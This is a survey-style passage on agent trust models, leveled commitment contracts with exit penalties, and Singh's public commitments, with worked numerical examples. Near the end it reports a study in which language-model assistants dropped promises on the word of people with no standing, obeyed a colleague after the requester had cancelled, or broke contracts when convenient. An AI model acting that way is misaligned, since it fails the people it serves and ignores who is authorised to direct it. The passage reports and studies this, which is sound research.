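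Griffiths and Luck tested clans in a simulation whose agents had random abilities, goals, plans, motivations and reliability. They compared three strengths of kinship with a control group without clans, averaging several runs covering 2,000 units of time. Stronger kinship reduced the number of failed interactions, and strong kinship also significantly increased the number of successful ones. With weak kinship, agents had fewer successes than the control group, which Griffiths and Luck attribute to agents spending time reasoning about clans instead of acting. Failures fell slightly under weak kinship because agents had fewer interactions.

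The paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the benefit of strong kinship is hard to judge. The control group differed only in having no clans, so the experiment doesn't show how much choosing partners by trust improves on choosing them at random. No agent could join or leave during a run, which removed the problem of newcomers.

### Learning from other agents' reports

Clan members can share what they know about outsiders. If agent *x* asks *n* members about agent *y*, it multiplies its trust in each member by that member's trust in *y* and takes the average:

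*R*xy = (*T*x1 × *T*1y + … + *T*xn × *T*ny) / *n*

In this formula *R* stands for reputation, not risk. Suppose *x* trusts two members at 0.8 and 0.5, and they report trust in *y* of 0.9 and 0.6. The reputation of *y* is then (0.72 + 0.30)/2 = 0.51. Because the formula multiplies each report by *x*'s trust in the reporter, doubt about the reporter lowers the reputation of *y*. If *x* has a trust of 0.5 in its only source, even a report of full trust gives *y* a reputation of 0.5, which may be lower than the default *x* gives a stranger.

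Later models use reports more carefully. FIRE, which Trung Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt published in 2006, combines four kinds of evidence: the agent's own experience, reports from witnesses, rules about relationships such as shared ownership, and references that a prospective partner has collected from its past partners. It gives recent ratings more weight than old ones.

TRAVOS, published the same year by Luke Teacy, Jigar Patel and colleagues, including Luck, estimates the probability that an agent will keep a commitment. After *s* kept commitments and *f* broken ones, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). A stranger starts at 0.5, and an agent with eight kept and two broken commitments has 9/12 = 0.75. If the agent making the estimate has too little experience of the other to be confident, it asks other agents. It compares each reporter's past reports with what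 happened afterwards, and gives little weight to reporters whose reports proved inaccurate.

### When the record misleads

A trust value reflects how an agent behaved under the motives it had at the time. If a robot earned a value of 0.9 while its tidiness motivation was strong, and its owner then assigns it to other work, its partners still rate it 0.9. Suppose each failure lowers trust by a fifth. The value falls to 0.72, then 0.58, then 0.46, so a partner that requires at least 0.5 suffers three failures before it stops asking. Other agents may have to go through similar failures themselves, because each keeps its own records.

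Griffiths responds by letting trust decay. Without new interactions, an agent's trust in a partner drifts back towards the default at a rate that depends on the agent's memory length. This limits the damage from outdated high trust, but it also erases high trust that is still deserved and lets a partner with a bad record recover by waiting. Decay does not help when a partner's motives have changed recently. Recruiting late helps more in that case, because the partner responds to the request according to its current motives, though these may still change before it finishes the job.

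A newcomer's chances depend on the default trust value that other agents give to strangers. If a pessimistic agent's default is below its own minimum for recruiting, it never asks a stranger for help, so the stranger cannot earn a higher value from it. An optimistic default avoids this problem but rewards an agent that breaks its commitments and returns under a new name. Reports and references help an honest newcomer that has worked elsewhere, but if it has never worked for anybody, some agent has to recruit it first without such evidence.

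Griffiths and Luck write that trust values "merely represent comparative values", so a trust of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of success. Comparative values are enough to rank the candidates for one action. They do not justify adding up risks over several steps, or adding risk to cost, even if the planner only needs to know which plan is better, because the totals depend on how far apart the values are and not just on their order.

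A plan with two successive steps, each with one candidate trusted at 0.9, has a risk of 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 = 2.22. A plan with one step and a candidate trusted at 0.5 has a risk of 2.00, so it counts as less risky. But if the trust values were independent probabilities, the two-step plan would succeed 81% of the time and the one-step plan 50%. The formula is also inconsistent between joint and successive actions. If the two agents trusted at 0.9 act together, the risk is 1/0.81 = 1.23 instead of 2.22, although the plan depends on both agents in either case.

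A probability like the one TRAVOS calculates removes this inconsistency, because a planner can multiply the probabilities for successive steps if the agents default independently. But the basic TRAVOS estimate weights old and new interactions equally, so it is still slow to reflect a change of motive.

Even with better estimates, the partner left beside the box can only choose someone else next time, and it gets nothing for the wasted trip. The agent that left loses some trust and perhaps some future help, but no step of the reasoning cycle takes this loss into account when the agent decides what to do next. Researchers have since used language models to test whether reputation can also deter agents from defaulting.

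## Letting agents leave a contract for an agreed price

A robot that must pay its partner a penalty for abandoning a shared job has a reason to stay, and the partner gets compensation if the robot leaves. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, built such penalties into contracts between self-interested agents. Under a leveled commitment contract, either party may leave at any time and for any reason, as long as it pays the other a sum they agreed on when they made the contract. The penalties set the level of commitment, which ranges from none, if they are zero, to full, if they are high enough that neither party ever leaves.

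Ordinary contracts also contain penalties, but mostly to discourage the parties from breaking the contract. Sandholm and Lesser treat leaving as a legitimate choice that an agent should make whenever it is worth the price.

### Binding contracts, free cancellation and contingency clauses

Most earlier negotiation systems for self-interested agents used full commitment, in which a contract binds both parties whatever happens later. A haulage agent under full commitment must turn down a customer who offers double the price, even if its first customer could easily find another truck.

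The contract net, a 1980 protocol for handing out tasks among cooperating agents, went to the other extreme. An agent that had contracted out a task could cancel it with a termination message, even if the other agent had already done part of the work. This was acceptable because the agents were not self-interested and needed no compensation for lost work.

Game theorists had a third solution, the contingency contract, whose obligations depend on later events. A delivery contract might lapse if a certain bridge closes, for example. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why this works badly for software agents:

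1. The owner often doesn't know every event that could matter, and programming all the known ones into the agent may take too much work.
2. The value of a contract can depend on combinations of events, including the agent's other negotiations. With 20 events that may or may not happen, there are over a million combinations to provide for.
3. Sometimes only one party can observe an event, and it may lie about it, as the diagnosis agent in Jennings's electricity network could have done.

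An agent with a leveled commitment contract does not have to give a reason for leaving, so it has nothing to lie about. It also does not have to foresee events, because it decides whether to leave once it knows what has happened. However, if the parties can list every event beforehand and verify each one, a contingency contract can in theory do better, since it can prescribe the best action in every case.

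### A supplier with a better offer

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a supplier 50 for a job. Before the work starts, the supplier gets an outside offer, equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The supplier can do only one of the jobs, and if it leaves, the buyer must pay 80 for a replacement. Together they would gain the outside offer and lose 80, so leaving makes them jointly better off only when the offer is above 80.

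If leaving is free, the supplier leaves whenever the offer exceeds 50, which happens half the time. These offers average 75, so the expected joint payoff is 0.5 × (80 − 75) = 2.5 lower than under full commitment. With a penalty of 30, the supplier leaves only when the offer exceeds 80, which happens one time in five. These offers average 90, so the expected joint payoff is 0.2 × (90 − 80) = 2 higher than under full commitment.

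The table gives expected gains over full commitment at a price of 50.

| Penalty | Supplier leaves above | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.5 | −15 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 4.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 30 gives the largest joint gain because it equals the buyer's loss when the supplier leaves (80 − 50). The supplier then leaves only if it gains more than the buyer loses.

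At this price the supplier keeps the whole gain, but the two can share it by lowering the price to 49 and raising the penalty to 31. The supplier still leaves only for an outside offer above 80. The buyer now pays 49 whether the supplier stays or leaves, since 80 − 31 = 49, so it saves 1. The supplier gets 49 when it stays, which happens four times in five, and an average of 90 − 31 = 59 when it leaves. Its overall average is 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 59 = 51, so it also gains 1. It would have refused a binding contract at 49, because waiting for the outside offer is worth 50 on average.

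### When each side leaves

Only the supplier has a reason to leave in this example. In Sandholm and Lesser's main model both parties may get outside offers, and each must decide without knowing what the other has been offered. Let *P* be the contract price, *B* the buyer's penalty and *S* the supplier's penalty. The buyer's best outside offer is to have the job done for *v*, and the supplier's is to do a job for *w*. In the sequential version of the game, the supplier declares first whether it is leaving. Its decision depends on what the buyer will do next:

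1. If the supplier leaves, the buyer is already free and collects *S*. It would gain nothing by leaving as well.
2. If the supplier stays, the buyer leaves when the outside price plus the penalty is below the contract price: *v* + *B* < *P*, or *v* < *P* − *B*. Call the probability of this π.
3. The supplier gets *w* − *S* by leaving. If it stays, it gets *w* + *B* with probability π, because the buyer leaves and pays the penalty, and *P* with probability 1 − π. Its expected payoff from staying is π(*w* + *B*) + (1 − π)*P*.

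The supplier therefore leaves when

*w* > *P* + (*S* + π*B*) / (1 − π)

A supplier that ignored the buyer's next move would leave when *w* > *P* + *S*. The strategic supplier has a higher threshold because the buyer may leave first, in which case the supplier is released from the contract without paying a penalty and collects one from the buyer.

In one of Sandholm and Lesser's numerical examples, *v* is uniform on 0 to 100 and *w* on 0 to 110. The price is 52.5, the buyer's penalty is 30 and the supplier's is 20. The buyer leaves when *v* is below 22.5, so π = 0.225. The supplier then leaves only when *w* is above about 87.0, instead of the 72.5 that would apply if it ignored the chance of the buyer leaving. Suppose its outside offer is 80. Leaving would give it 60, but staying has an expected value of 0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4, so it stays. If the buyer stays too, the supplier gets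 only 52.5. Because parties wait in this way, some contracts survive even though both parties would have been better off if one had left.

Even so, both sides expect to gain from this contract. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. Under the leveled contract, the buyer pays about 45.8 on average and the supplier receives about 61.7, counting penalties. Each can still take an unusually good outside offer, and can fall back on the contract if its outside offer is bad.

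The parties can also declare at the same time. If both leave, the rule can be that both pay their penalties or that neither does. Strategic agents are again less willing to leave than agents that ignore the other's decision. With the same contract price, a buyer's penalty of 26.25 and a supplier's penalty of 30, a buyer that ignored the supplier's decision would leave for an outside price below 26.25, and a supplier that ignored the buyer's would leave for one above 82.5. For strategic agents, these thresholds become 20.5 and 90.2 if both pay, and 19.0 and 88.7 if neither pays.

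Simultaneous declarations need protection against an agent that waits to hear the other's decision first. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both agents send their decisions in encrypted form and release the keys only after both messages have arrived.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sandholm and Lesser proved two main results for the sequential game and both simultaneous versions. The first is that in some situations, both agents would accept a leveled commitment contract even though no full commitment contract is acceptable to both. The numerical example above proves this for the sequential game.

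The other result is that, for any full commitment contract, some leveled contract gives both parties a higher expected payoff, provided there is some chance of a worthwhile exit. This holds if the supplier's outside offer might exceed what the buyer expects to pay elsewhere, or if the buyer's outside price might fall below what the supplier expects to earn elsewhere. The proof uses a contract that only one party ever leaves. The price and penalty make the other party slightly better off than under full commitment whether or not the first one leaves, as a price of 49 and a penalty of 31 do for the buyer. The outside offers of the party that stays must be limited, so that a high enough penalty can stop it from leaving.

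The theorems assume two risk-neutral agents, which care only about their average payoff. Each agent wants only one contract, their outside offers are independent, and both know how likely each offer is. The theorems show that a good contract exists, but not that the agents will find it or agree on it.

Sandholm and Lesser also describe situations where leveled contracts help nobody. A supplier may have to turn down a firm offer before it knows whether the buyer will stay in the contract. If the supplier's remaining options are too poor after the offer expires, no leveled contract improves on full commitment.

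Wrong beliefs can make such a contract look attractive anyway. In their example, a supplier with no fallback turns down a firm offer of 55 for a contract at 60, which the buyer can leave by paying 10. The supplier believes the buyer's outside price will be between 50 and 150, so it expects the buyer to stay. In fact the price is uniform on 0 to 100, so the buyer leaves half the time and the supplier gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 on average. When only one party's future is uncertain, such a mistake harms only the agent that makes it, but when both futures are uncertain, it can also harm the other party.

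### Setting the penalties

Under the same contract, agents leave at different thresholds depending on whether they declare in turn or at the same time, and on who pays if both leave. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, showed that the expected joint payoff is nevertheless the same when the price and penalties are optimized for each version. Agents can also divide the gain in any proportion without reducing it. In the supplier example, contracts of 50 with a penalty of 30, 49 with 31, and 48 with 32 all produce a joint gain of 2, because the supplier leaves above 80 in all three. The equivalence fails if the agents are not risk neutral.

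A designer can therefore choose between the versions on other grounds. If both agents have offers good enough to leave for, they make two payments under the rule that both pay, one under sequential declaration, and none under the rule that neither pays. Sequential declaration has the advantage that the agents' best strategies are always unique. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives methods for calculating the thresholds and the best contract, including for contracts with more than two parties.

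In a network of contracts, one agent's exit may make it worthwhile for another agent to leave a different contract, and the agents may leave and remake the same deals endlessly. Andersson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, found that these loops stop if penalties rise over time according to a global clock, but that a separate clock for each contract doesn't guarantee this.

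### Testing penalties in simulated markets

Andersson and Sandholm also simulated sequences of contracts. Leveled commitment protocols produced significantly better results than full commitment protocols of the same type, but differed little from one another. Their later study, *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000), compared myopic agents, which consider only the immediate gain, with agents that look ahead. Low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting, and the size of the penalty mattered less for agents that looked ahead.

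In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, An and Lesser (2011) let agents negotiate the penalty for leaving a contract along with its price. In earlier applications, the system designer had fixed the penalty, either as a set amount or as a share of the price. The simulated markets had 2 to 20 buyers, who could do a task themselves at a cost of 50 to 100, and 2 to 20 suppliers, whose cost was 0 to 50. Random pairs met to negotiate, and an agent that made a new contract had to leave its old one.

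The table gives the agents' total cost divided by the lowest possible total, so a lower number is better. In the mixed markets, each agent chose at random whether to look ahead.

| Penalty | Myopic agents | Agents that look ahead | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Fixed at 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 10% of price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
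| 30% of price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |
| Negotiated | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |

Among myopic agents, raising the fixed penalty from 0 to 10 improved the result far more than any further change to it. Without a penalty, agents left contracts four times as often as with a penalty of 10. A designer who doesn't know the best penalty can therefore get much of the benefit from a rough guess.

Negotiated penalties did best in all three columns, but there was little negotiation. The buyer proposed the price and the penalty, and the supplier could only accept or refuse. Myopic buyers followed a fixed rule that set higher penalties for lower prices, to keep suppliers from abandoning cheap contracts. The advantage may therefore come from fitting the penalty to each contract rather than from bargaining.

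Markets of myopic agents also did better than markets of agents that looked ahead, partly because myopic agents made 27% more contracts per buyer. But when both kinds of buyer competed in the same market, those that looked ahead had lower costs. Looking ahead therefore helped the individual buyer but hurt the group, much as defection does in a social dilemma.

### Collecting the penalty

These results all assume that an agent pays the penalty when it leaves. Suppose the supplier with a price of 49 and a penalty of 31 can disappear without paying. It then leaves whenever it is offered more than 49, and the buyer's expected cost rises from 49 to 64.8. If the buyer collects the penalty half the time, its expected cost is 54.5, which is still more than the 50 it would pay under a binding contract.

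Human owners can sue one another, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a software agent cannot be sued. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, add that people can start and shut down such agents at will, so the agents may have no stable reputation to lose. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents built on language models broke contracts when it was convenient, and argues that reliable performance will need real institutional incentives.

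One remedy is to take the money in advance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing resources, which they lose if they break a contract, or that a third party holds the payment until somebody verifies the work. *The Agent Economy* proposes using a smart contract for this, a blockchain program that holds the funds and releases them when set conditions are met. A deposit of 31 would solve the supplier problem, but it ties up money and excludes agents that have none.

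Deposits also bring back part of the verification problem that leveled commitment was meant to avoid. Nobody has to check why an agent left, but an agent may stay and do the job badly, or falsely claim to have finished. The program can require a cryptographic proof that a computation was completed, but moving a box to a storage room produces no such proof, so somebody has to inspect the result.

Courts do not guarantee that penalties will be collected either. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) notes that a party can use various legal doctrines to escape a penalty that no legal theory of damages supports. The penalty clauses may also fail to cover what happened, in which case someone has to calculate damages afterwards.

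*Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) describes one method, which compensates the victim so that it is as well off as it would have been under its best alternative contract. If the buyer could originally have hired someone else for 55, it receives 80 − 55 = 25. A supplier that foresees this leaves for any offer above 75, including those between 75 and 80 that leave the buyer and supplier combined worse off.

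### Losses to agents outside the contract

The penalty compensates only the other party to the contract. Suppose each time the supplier leaves, the delay costs the buyer's customer 15. The supplier leaves one time in five, so the customer loses 3 on average. The buyer and supplier still gain 2 between them, but the three together lose 1.

The buyer could promise to compensate the customer and pass the cost on to the supplier through the penalty. The buyer would then lose 45 if the supplier left, so it would ask for a penalty of 45 at a price of 50. The supplier would leave only above 95, and the total gain would be 0.125. This works only if somebody knows about the customer's loss when the parties set the penalty. In a cooperative plan with many steps, the agents that lose most may be several steps away and have no contract with the agent that leaves.

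### Motives that have no price

Sandholm and Lesser present their model in terms of outside offers but say that it covers any change in what a contract is worth to an agent, such as one caused by a broken machine or a better calculation. An agent can apply the model only if it can weigh the change against the penalty. The warehouse robot that goes to recharge compares tidiness with vitality, and neither is measured in money. Unless its designer decides how much a penalty of 30 should count against a low battery, the robot will leave at the same moment as before, and the payment will compensate its partner without affecting the robot's decision. If the penalty counts too heavily, the robot may stay until its battery fails during a lift.

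People also don't always respond to a penalty as the model predicts. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After the centres introduced a fine, significantly more parents came late, and lateness did not fall when the centres removed the fine. One reading is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine made them see lateness as something they could pay for.

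Leveled commitment is meant to let agents leave at a fair price, so more exits are not a problem if the price covers the harm. The risk is setting the price too low for agents that would otherwise have kept their word for other reasons. Griffiths and Luck's clan members, for example, help one another partly out of kinship. Agents may also care about their reputation for reliability, which Teague and Sonenberg considered alongside leveled commitment in *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts*. The day-care result comes from human parents, so it doesn't show that software agents would react the same way. But it gives designers a reason to test a penalty before relying on it, because removing the penalty later may not restore the earlier behaviour.

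## Holding agents to public obligations they may break

A penalty fixed in advance determines what an agent owes when it leaves a contract, but not whether the agent had promised anything or who else may end the promise. In the 1990s, Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who drew on social psychology, approached these questions by treating a commitment as a relation between two agents rather than a state of one agent's mind.

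Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of a friend who promises him a ride to the airport and doesn't turn up. The friend may be thoroughly trustworthy and may have forgotten or had an emergency, but he has still violated his commitment. Singh can tell this from the friend's absence, without knowing his beliefs or intentions.

Joint persistent goals don't allow this judgement, because they consist of what the team members believe and want. A public commitment to lift the box would still exist while the warehouse robot sat on its charger, and the robot's partner could cite the commitment.

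Singh also objects to defining commitments in terms of mutual belief. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. If the commitment were a mutual belief, it would end as soon as Alessia doubted any of the beliefs about each other's beliefs that mutual belief requires, and she could not complain if Bianca never delivered the camera. In ordinary trade, the offer binds Bianca even if neither of them expects her to honour it.

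Castelfranchi agrees with Singh that a commitment cannot be reduced to mental states, but he gives an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions a larger role. Singh replies that nobody can inspect those states when agents come from different designers, so nobody could establish whether a commitment that depended on them existed.

### The life of one promise

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gives a commitment a debtor, a creditor, a condition that discharges it, and a context group. The context group is the organisation in which the commitment arises, such as an online marketplace, and it settles disputes between the two parties. Later versions add an antecedent, which must hold before the debtor has to deliver, and usually leave the context group unwritten:

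C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

Bookie's offer to sell Alice a book for $12 is written C(Bookie, Alice, $12, book). The table shows how this commitment moves through the life cycle in Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*.

| Event | State of Bookie's commitment |
|---|---|
| Bookie makes the offer | Conditional |
| Alice pays $12 | Detached: Bookie now owes the book outright |
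| Alice receives the book | Satisfied (discharged) |
| The time for payment runs out | Expired |
| Bookie cancels before Alice pays | Terminated |
| Alice releases Bookie, before or after paying | Terminated |
| Bookie cancels after Alice pays, or can no longer deliver | Violated |

Cancelling is harmless before Alice pays but is a violation afterwards. The commitment also binds only Bookie. If Bookie sends the book before Alice pays, he has satisfied his commitment, but Alice owes him $12 only if she made a commitment of her own.

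The debtor can create or cancel the commitment, and the creditor or the context group can release the debtor from it. Alice can assign the commitment to her friend Bob, so that Bookie owes him the book instead. Bookie can delegate it to another seller, Charlie. In Chopra and Singh's version of delegation, Bookie stays committed to Alice as well unless he also cancels.

Under these rules, an agent has complied if it ends the interaction owing nothing under a detached commitment. Anyone who can see the messages and deliveries can check this.

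### When an agent's goals and promises come apart

An agent's goals also have a life cycle, but it is private. The agent can consider, activate, suspend or drop a goal without telling anybody, whereas a commitment takes effect as soon as the debtor announces it.

An agent's commitments and goals can differ from the start. In Singh's example, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 passengers stay away, it honors its commitment to everyone who turns up. If fewer stay away, it compensates those left behind and still profits on average. Singh does not count this as deception, because the airline may sincerely expect no more than 100 people to turn up.

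Telang and colleagues wrote rules that an agent can follow to make its goals and commitments consistent again. Under one rule, Bookie adopts the goal of delivering the book when Alice pays. Under another, an agent withdraws an offer when it drops the goal that led it to make the offer. Under a third, a debtor that no longer has any goal of delivering cancels the commitment and so violates it, because the sanctions may harm the debtor less than performing would.

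They proved that an agent following these rules always returns to a state in which its goals and commitments match. The proof assumes that the agent eventually acts on every goal and commitment, and that none of them switches on and off forever. But matching is a weaker property than keeping promises. If Bookie takes the $12, loses interest in delivering and cancels, his goals and commitments match again even though Alice never receives the book.

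Telang and colleagues could show that all the agents achieve their goals only by adding assumptions that restrict the agents' autonomy. Their model also leaves out penalties and the context group, so a designer can't use it to work out how large a sanction must be to keep Bookie interested.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines two ways a designer can get agents to follow a rule. Regimentation makes the bad behaviour impossible, which reduces the agents' autonomy. Sanctioning leaves it possible but takes resources from agents that choose it. Telang and colleagues give an example of each. In the AMELI platform, a controller program between an agent and the rest of the system blocks forbidden actions. A marketplace that uses sanctions may close a buyer's account after she wins an auction and fails to pay.

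Regimentation works for actions that a gateway can block, such as a bid above an agent's credit limit. It works less well for promises, because agents usually break them by doing nothing. If a controller blocked Bookie's cancellation message, the commitment to Alice would remain valid, but she still wouldn't have the book.

Singh rejects regimentation for autonomous agents. In his account, only an agent's own communications can commit it. The agent therefore uses its autonomy when it decides what to promise, and sanctions hold it to that choice.

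The argument is weaker for commitments that come with a role. Singh (1999) notes that an agent may be unable to drop these commitments without giving up the role or leaving the group. He compares this with a caste society, where people are born into their roles and can leave only by dying, and remarks that most applied multi-agent systems of the time were similar. For example, if an owner installs a program as a warehouse's night porter, the owner chose that role, not the program.

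Castelfranchi would restrict the debtor more by requiring the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists, partly because an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming someone. Singh answers that the victim can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it. Requiring acceptance would also leave no way to describe a standing offer that the customer is still considering. Singh also opposes requiring the creditor's consent for cancellation, because that would be regimentation. He lets the debtor cancel at will and leaves the context group to decide what follows.

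Designers can also write the terms of cancellation into the system. Singh and Huhns (1999), in *Social Abstractions for Information Agents*, call such terms metacommitments and give this example:

cancel(*x*, C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *G*)) ⇒ create(*x*, C(*x*, *y*, *q*, *G*))

Here *x* is the debtor, *y* the creditor and *G* the context group. The debtor may cancel its commitment to bring about *p* if it commits to *q* instead. For instance, Bookie might be free to cancel a paid order as long as he commits to a refund.

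### Why a system should tolerate some violations

Singh argues for leaving violations possible by comparing two cancellations. In the first, a tsunami destroys the factory, and the merchant cancels the order and refunds the customer. In the second, the merchant cancels because it can now get a higher price. A marketplace can excuse the first and punish the second by withdrawing the merchant's credentials or going to court. A rule that forbade all cancellation would treat both merchants alike, even though the first could not deliver the goods.

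The overbooked airline illustrates another reason to tolerate broken commitments. If it could never break a commitment, it would have to sell only 100 tickets and fly with empty seats whenever somebody missed the plane.

But a marketplace that excuses some cancellations has to find out why each one happened, and the merchant with the better offer has a reason to falsely claim a flood. Leveled commitment contracts avoid this problem because agents can cancel without giving a reason. Singh calls cancelling for a higher price egregious, while Sandholm and Lesser consider it legitimate if the agent pays the agreed penalty. Singh's framework leaves the content of cancellation rules open, so a context group could adopt Sandholm and Lesser's view by letting agents cancel if they pay the penalty.

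### Who may release an agent's promise

Agents built on language models now make promises in ordinary chat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) counts a promise an agent makes to a user as the agent's own, but not a promise in an email it drafts for the user to send. When a team shares one assistant, the assistant also has to identify which team members can cancel a promise it made to one of them.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do so, in words the researchers wrote for it, and later somebody tries to cancel. The cancellation counts only if it comes from Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises, so a person who outranks Alice cannot cancel on rank alone.

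The researchers built fifteen situations that differed in who spoke and how. The speaker might cancel directly, drop a hint, report that Alice had cancelled, or claim that the booking was impossible. In one situation Alice herself cancelled, and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Combining these situations with two policies, two waiting times, eight kinds of task and three wordings gave 1,440 episodes. The researchers tuned the experiment on two kinds of task and took their results from the 1,080 episodes covering the other six.

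The table gives percentages of runs without and then with a policy on releases. Under the policy, only the requester or someone they named could cancel, and the assistant had to check any other cancellation with the requester.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Dropped it, without asking, for someone with no standing | Carried it out after a valid release | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead" after the creditor cancelled |
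|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 18 / 13 | 67 / 62 | 94 / 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 19 / 5 | 53 / 43 | 100 / 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 61 / 56 | 32 / 25 | 67 / 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 64 / 21 | 4 / 8 | 72 / 11 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 / 28 | 58 / 24 | 21 / 49 | 72 / 44 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 / 17 | 28 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 |

The first column shows how often each model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, which is the baseline for the second. Llama's rates were about the same in both columns, so it was mostly forgetting promises rather than obeying the wrong person. The second column also averages over direct orders, hints and automated notices. When a colleague of Alice's own rank cancelled directly and there was no policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%, far above their rates of forgetting. When the colleague only hinted,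 gpt-6.1-sol checked with Alice 92% of the time.

A manager's direct cancellation worked on these two models in 97% and 100% of runs. Wei and colleagues don't count this as an error when there is no policy, because it is then unclear whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request.

The smaller models had the opposite problem. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The policy did little to correct this because the model had already heard from the right person but had lost track of whether the promise still held.

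Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise, its creditor and its current status. With the ledger but not the policy, four of them almost stopped carrying out promises they had been released from, and Gemma's rate fell from 53% to 4%. But in 42% to 85% of runs, the models also recorded releases from people with no standing to grant them, and then acted on those releases. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four improved by 4 to 10 points, within the margin of error.

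A record of who owns a promise can do harm if it omits the promise's status. When the researchers supplied such a record, Gemma carried out promises it had been released from in 74% of runs instead of 53%, because the record still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. An agent needs a record of the promise's whole life cycle, including who may change each state.

The chats were scripted, and the assistant had nothing to gain by dropping a promise. The experiment therefore measures whether agents can follow the rules of public commitment, not whether self-interested agents would choose to. An agent that wanted to get out of a promise would have another reason to accept a doubtful release from it.

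### When both parties behave well and still disagree

Knowing who may cancel is not enough if the debtor and the creditor see events in a different order, as Bookie and Alice did when their messages crossed. Telang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents communicate synchronously. Chopra and Singh instead worked out rules that bring the two records back into agreement:

1. A repeated offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. When Alice's rejection crosses Bookie's repeated offer, both now conclude that no offer stands.
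2. Rejecting or cancelling a commitment also removes every weaker one. If Alice turns down two books for $12, she has turned down one book for $12.
3. A rejection that arrives before the offer counts as if the offer had already been made.
4. A party that learns something the other needs to know must pass it on. Suppose Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear, and she is in a basement. Bob can see the sky, so he has to tell her.
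5. When payment and cancellation cross, the party without the agreed priority gives way. If payment has priority, Bookie must renew his promise when the money arrives. If cancellation has priority, Alice must release him.

The first rule makes it harder to repeat an offer on purpose, so Bookie has to label a renewed offer as a new deal. Some current designs use similar labels. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each delegated task a record with an identifier, the version of the terms, the commitment's state and each party's duties in that state.

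Chopra and Singh proved that with these rules, once all messages and required notices have arrived, the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor is counting on. This requires a network that delivers every message and keeps messages from the same sender in order. Chopra and Singh also considered having agents confirm each change to one another, but Bookie would then have needed Alice's approval to cancel.

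The proof does not cover cheating. If payment takes priority, Alice can read Bookie's cancellation, pay anyway and claim that the messages crossed. If cancellation takes priority, Bookie can wait for the money and then cancel. Exposing either of them requires a witness who knows when each message arrived.

### Monitors and lasting identities

Sanctions need such a witness for every kind of violation. Singh therefore advises designers to define commitments by what others can observe. For example, a music shop should promise a cello string of a certain make rather than the oldest one in its stock, because no customer could check which string is oldest.

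Using a central monitor to watch for broken obligations becomes impractical in large, distributed systems. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) proposes that agents enforce the rules themselves, and gives them a language for representing both rules and sanctions. This spreads the work but gives self-interested agents no reason to do it. If punishing Bookie takes Charlie time and the benefit goes to future customers, Charlie may leave it to somebody else.

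The sanction must also reach the agent that broke the obligation. Suppose a seller gains 10 by breaking a promise and the marketplace fines violators 15. If the marketplace detects 80% of violations and can still find the seller in 80% of those cases, the expected fine is 0.8 × 0.8 × 15 = 9.6, so the seller still profits on average by breaking the promise.

Singh's definition of an agent in *Commitments for Business Processes* includes a persistent identity. Disposable software agents lack one, so a marketplace achieves little by closing a seller's account if the seller can soon open another.

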